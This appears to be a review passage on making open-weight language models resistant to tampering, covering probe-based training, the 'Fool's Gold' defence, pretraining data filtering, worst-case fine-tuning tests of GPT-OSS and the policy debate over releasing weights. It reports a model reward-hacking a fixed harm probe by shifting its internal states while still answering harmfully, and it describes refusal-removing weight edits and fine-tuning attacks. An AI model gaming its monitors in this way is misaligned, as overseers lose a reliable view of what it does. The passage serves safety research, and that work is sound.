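Preference training rewards answers that look safe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead uses the model's internal states as the training signal. A probe is a small classifier that reads these states and predicts whether the model is producing something harmful. For a linear probe, the score of a token with internal state h is:

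z(h) = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and a positive score indicates harm. The model then writes its own answers, and training reduces the average over their tokens of:

max( 0, 1 + z(h) )

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. A KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

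Training against a fixed probe failed. The loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40, because the model had learned to move its internal states across the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. This is reward hacking against a classifier instead of a reward model. Harmfulness fell when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, and its score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

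On Mistral 7B, the method balanced safety and capability better than DPO with small datasets and about equally well with 5,000 pairs. It was also robust to a common weight edit that removes refusals. The edit changed the harmfulness of probe-trained models by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76.

This is partly because explicit refusals made up at most 1% of these models' responses to harmful requests, so an edit aimed at refusals has little to remove. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially Mistral's, were garbled because the probe penalises harmful states without specifying what a good answer looks like. The honesty experiment did not have this problem.

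Critics worry that such training will teach a model to evade the tools researchers use to inspect it. In these experiments, newly trained probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before. But the researchers did not test attacks designed specifically against the defence, and they note that such attacks have defeated related methods. Resistance to one edit is also weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning, which TamperBench found highly effective.

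### Making harmful answers unreliable

Another approach is to make a model's answers to dangerous requests useless if someone removes its refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains a model to behave normally as released but to give plausible, wrong answers to these requests once its refusals are gone. The training simulates this removal and applies SFT, then DPO, to the model in that state. The DPO stage uses an answer with an error that makes it unusable as the chosen response and a usable answer as the rejected one. Other terms in the loss preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary answers.

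Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, first used a harmless marker phrase to check that a model can be trained to behave differently once its weights are modified. The model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers as released and in 99.98% after modification. He then tested the full defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. For seven of them, an LLM judge found a fatal error in 51% to 90% of the answers after modification, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20%, half the required minimum.

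Repeated sampling can recover correct information, which is a serious weakness of the defence. On a small set of test prompts, it produced a fully usable answer 8.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 62.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B. The defence also fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is already public, and it does not protect against jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. A wrong procedure is not necessarily safe either. The defence could also harm legitimate users, such as a security or medical team that removes excessive refusals without knowing that some answers are now deliberately wrong.

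### Filtering the pretraining data

Later training cannot simply uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

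O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal states when it handles harmful material.

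In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than the compute, since building the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000. They did not measure how data quality affects relearning.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what the fine-tuning result means. Two models can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Suppose one model computes w · x, while another stores v = 10w and computes 0.1 · v · x. In the second model, the gradient for v is a tenth as large, and any change in v has a tenth of the effect on the output, so the model learns 100 times more slowly under plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. The paper reports that rewriting the weights of the unfiltered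 model from *Deep Ignorance* in an equivalent form took little compute and reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance.

Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that filtering makes knowledge hard to restore. Filtering does still remove knowledge, since before anyone tampers with the models, the unfiltered one can answer the questions, however its weights are written, and the filtered one mostly cannot. How hard that knowledge is to restore is less certain than the original result suggested.

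Later work supports filtering in other settings. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at others. Restoring the ability took more resources for larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge, their stand-in for dangerous material, throughout pretraining. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been through filtering.

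Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. For GPT-OSS, released in August 2025, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

### What filtering leaves to preference training

Filtering and preference training protect against different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it does not seem to work for tendencies such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests, which need no special facts. In earlier experiments that they review, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Preference training can teach a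 model to decline harmful requests, although the refusals remain fragile.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt, which matters for agents that can search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

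Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology, because finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill. Removing enough data to prevent a model from doing this could make it a poor programmer. Even in biology, a filter aimed at weapons can remove material that vaccine researchers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful text.

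Filtering also has to happen before or during pretraining, so a project that starts from someone else's base model, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, inherits whatever knowledge is in it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so it is still unclear how well strict filtering works in a leading model.

### Worst-case testing before release

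Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the usual measure of an open model's safety, how often the released version refuses harmful requests, ignores what happens after someone changes the weights. Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS, they made the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not build such a model from scratch.

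A version of GPT-OSS trained to comply with unsafe requests refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. It improved considerably but still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of the company's four main biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. The modified GPT-OSS usually scored slightly higher than the other open models on these tests.

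In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither GPT-OSS nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which training on security problems did not fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that GPT-OSS did not reach High capability in either field.

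Such a test can miss dangers. Wallace and colleagues had limited specialist data and fairly simple tools, and they warn that more pretraining on the filtered biology texts might have made the model more capable. Someone may also find a better method years later, while the weights are still in circulation. When comparing GPT-OSS with other open models, however, OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much GPT-OSS added.

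Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass even as the models gradually reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit. The GPT-OSS results also provide little evidence about newer models such as Kimi K3, which could complete a simulated network attack without any malicious training.

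### The argument over releasing weights

The release of Kimi K3 turned these technical questions into a political dispute. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models, increase competition and give users control over their own data. It also argues that open weights benefit safety, because outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws, defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and a few closed models would be single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released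 and that modified versions are hard to trace.

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says his company has never advocated a ban. But he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, an attacker might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Since nobody can withdraw released weights, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

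Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open ones.

TamperBench undermines any argument for release that relies on a model's refusals, because all the models lost most of their protection. It also supports release in one respect, since outsiders could measure this loss only because they had the weights. Neither point settles whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more. The answer probably differs between cybersecurity, where defenders can fix software quickly, and biology, where they have no similarly quick fix.

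National restrictions would have limited reach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading ones are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Hedlin concludes that the US should develop safer open models. That would give users a better choice, but it would not stop a malicious user from downloading a less safe model.

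Testing before release is the most likely point of agreement, since the letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. They do not explain what should happen to a model that fails. More preference training would not make the model safe to release, because users could undo that training. The developer could instead train a new model on filtered data, limit access to selected users, or keep the weights closed.
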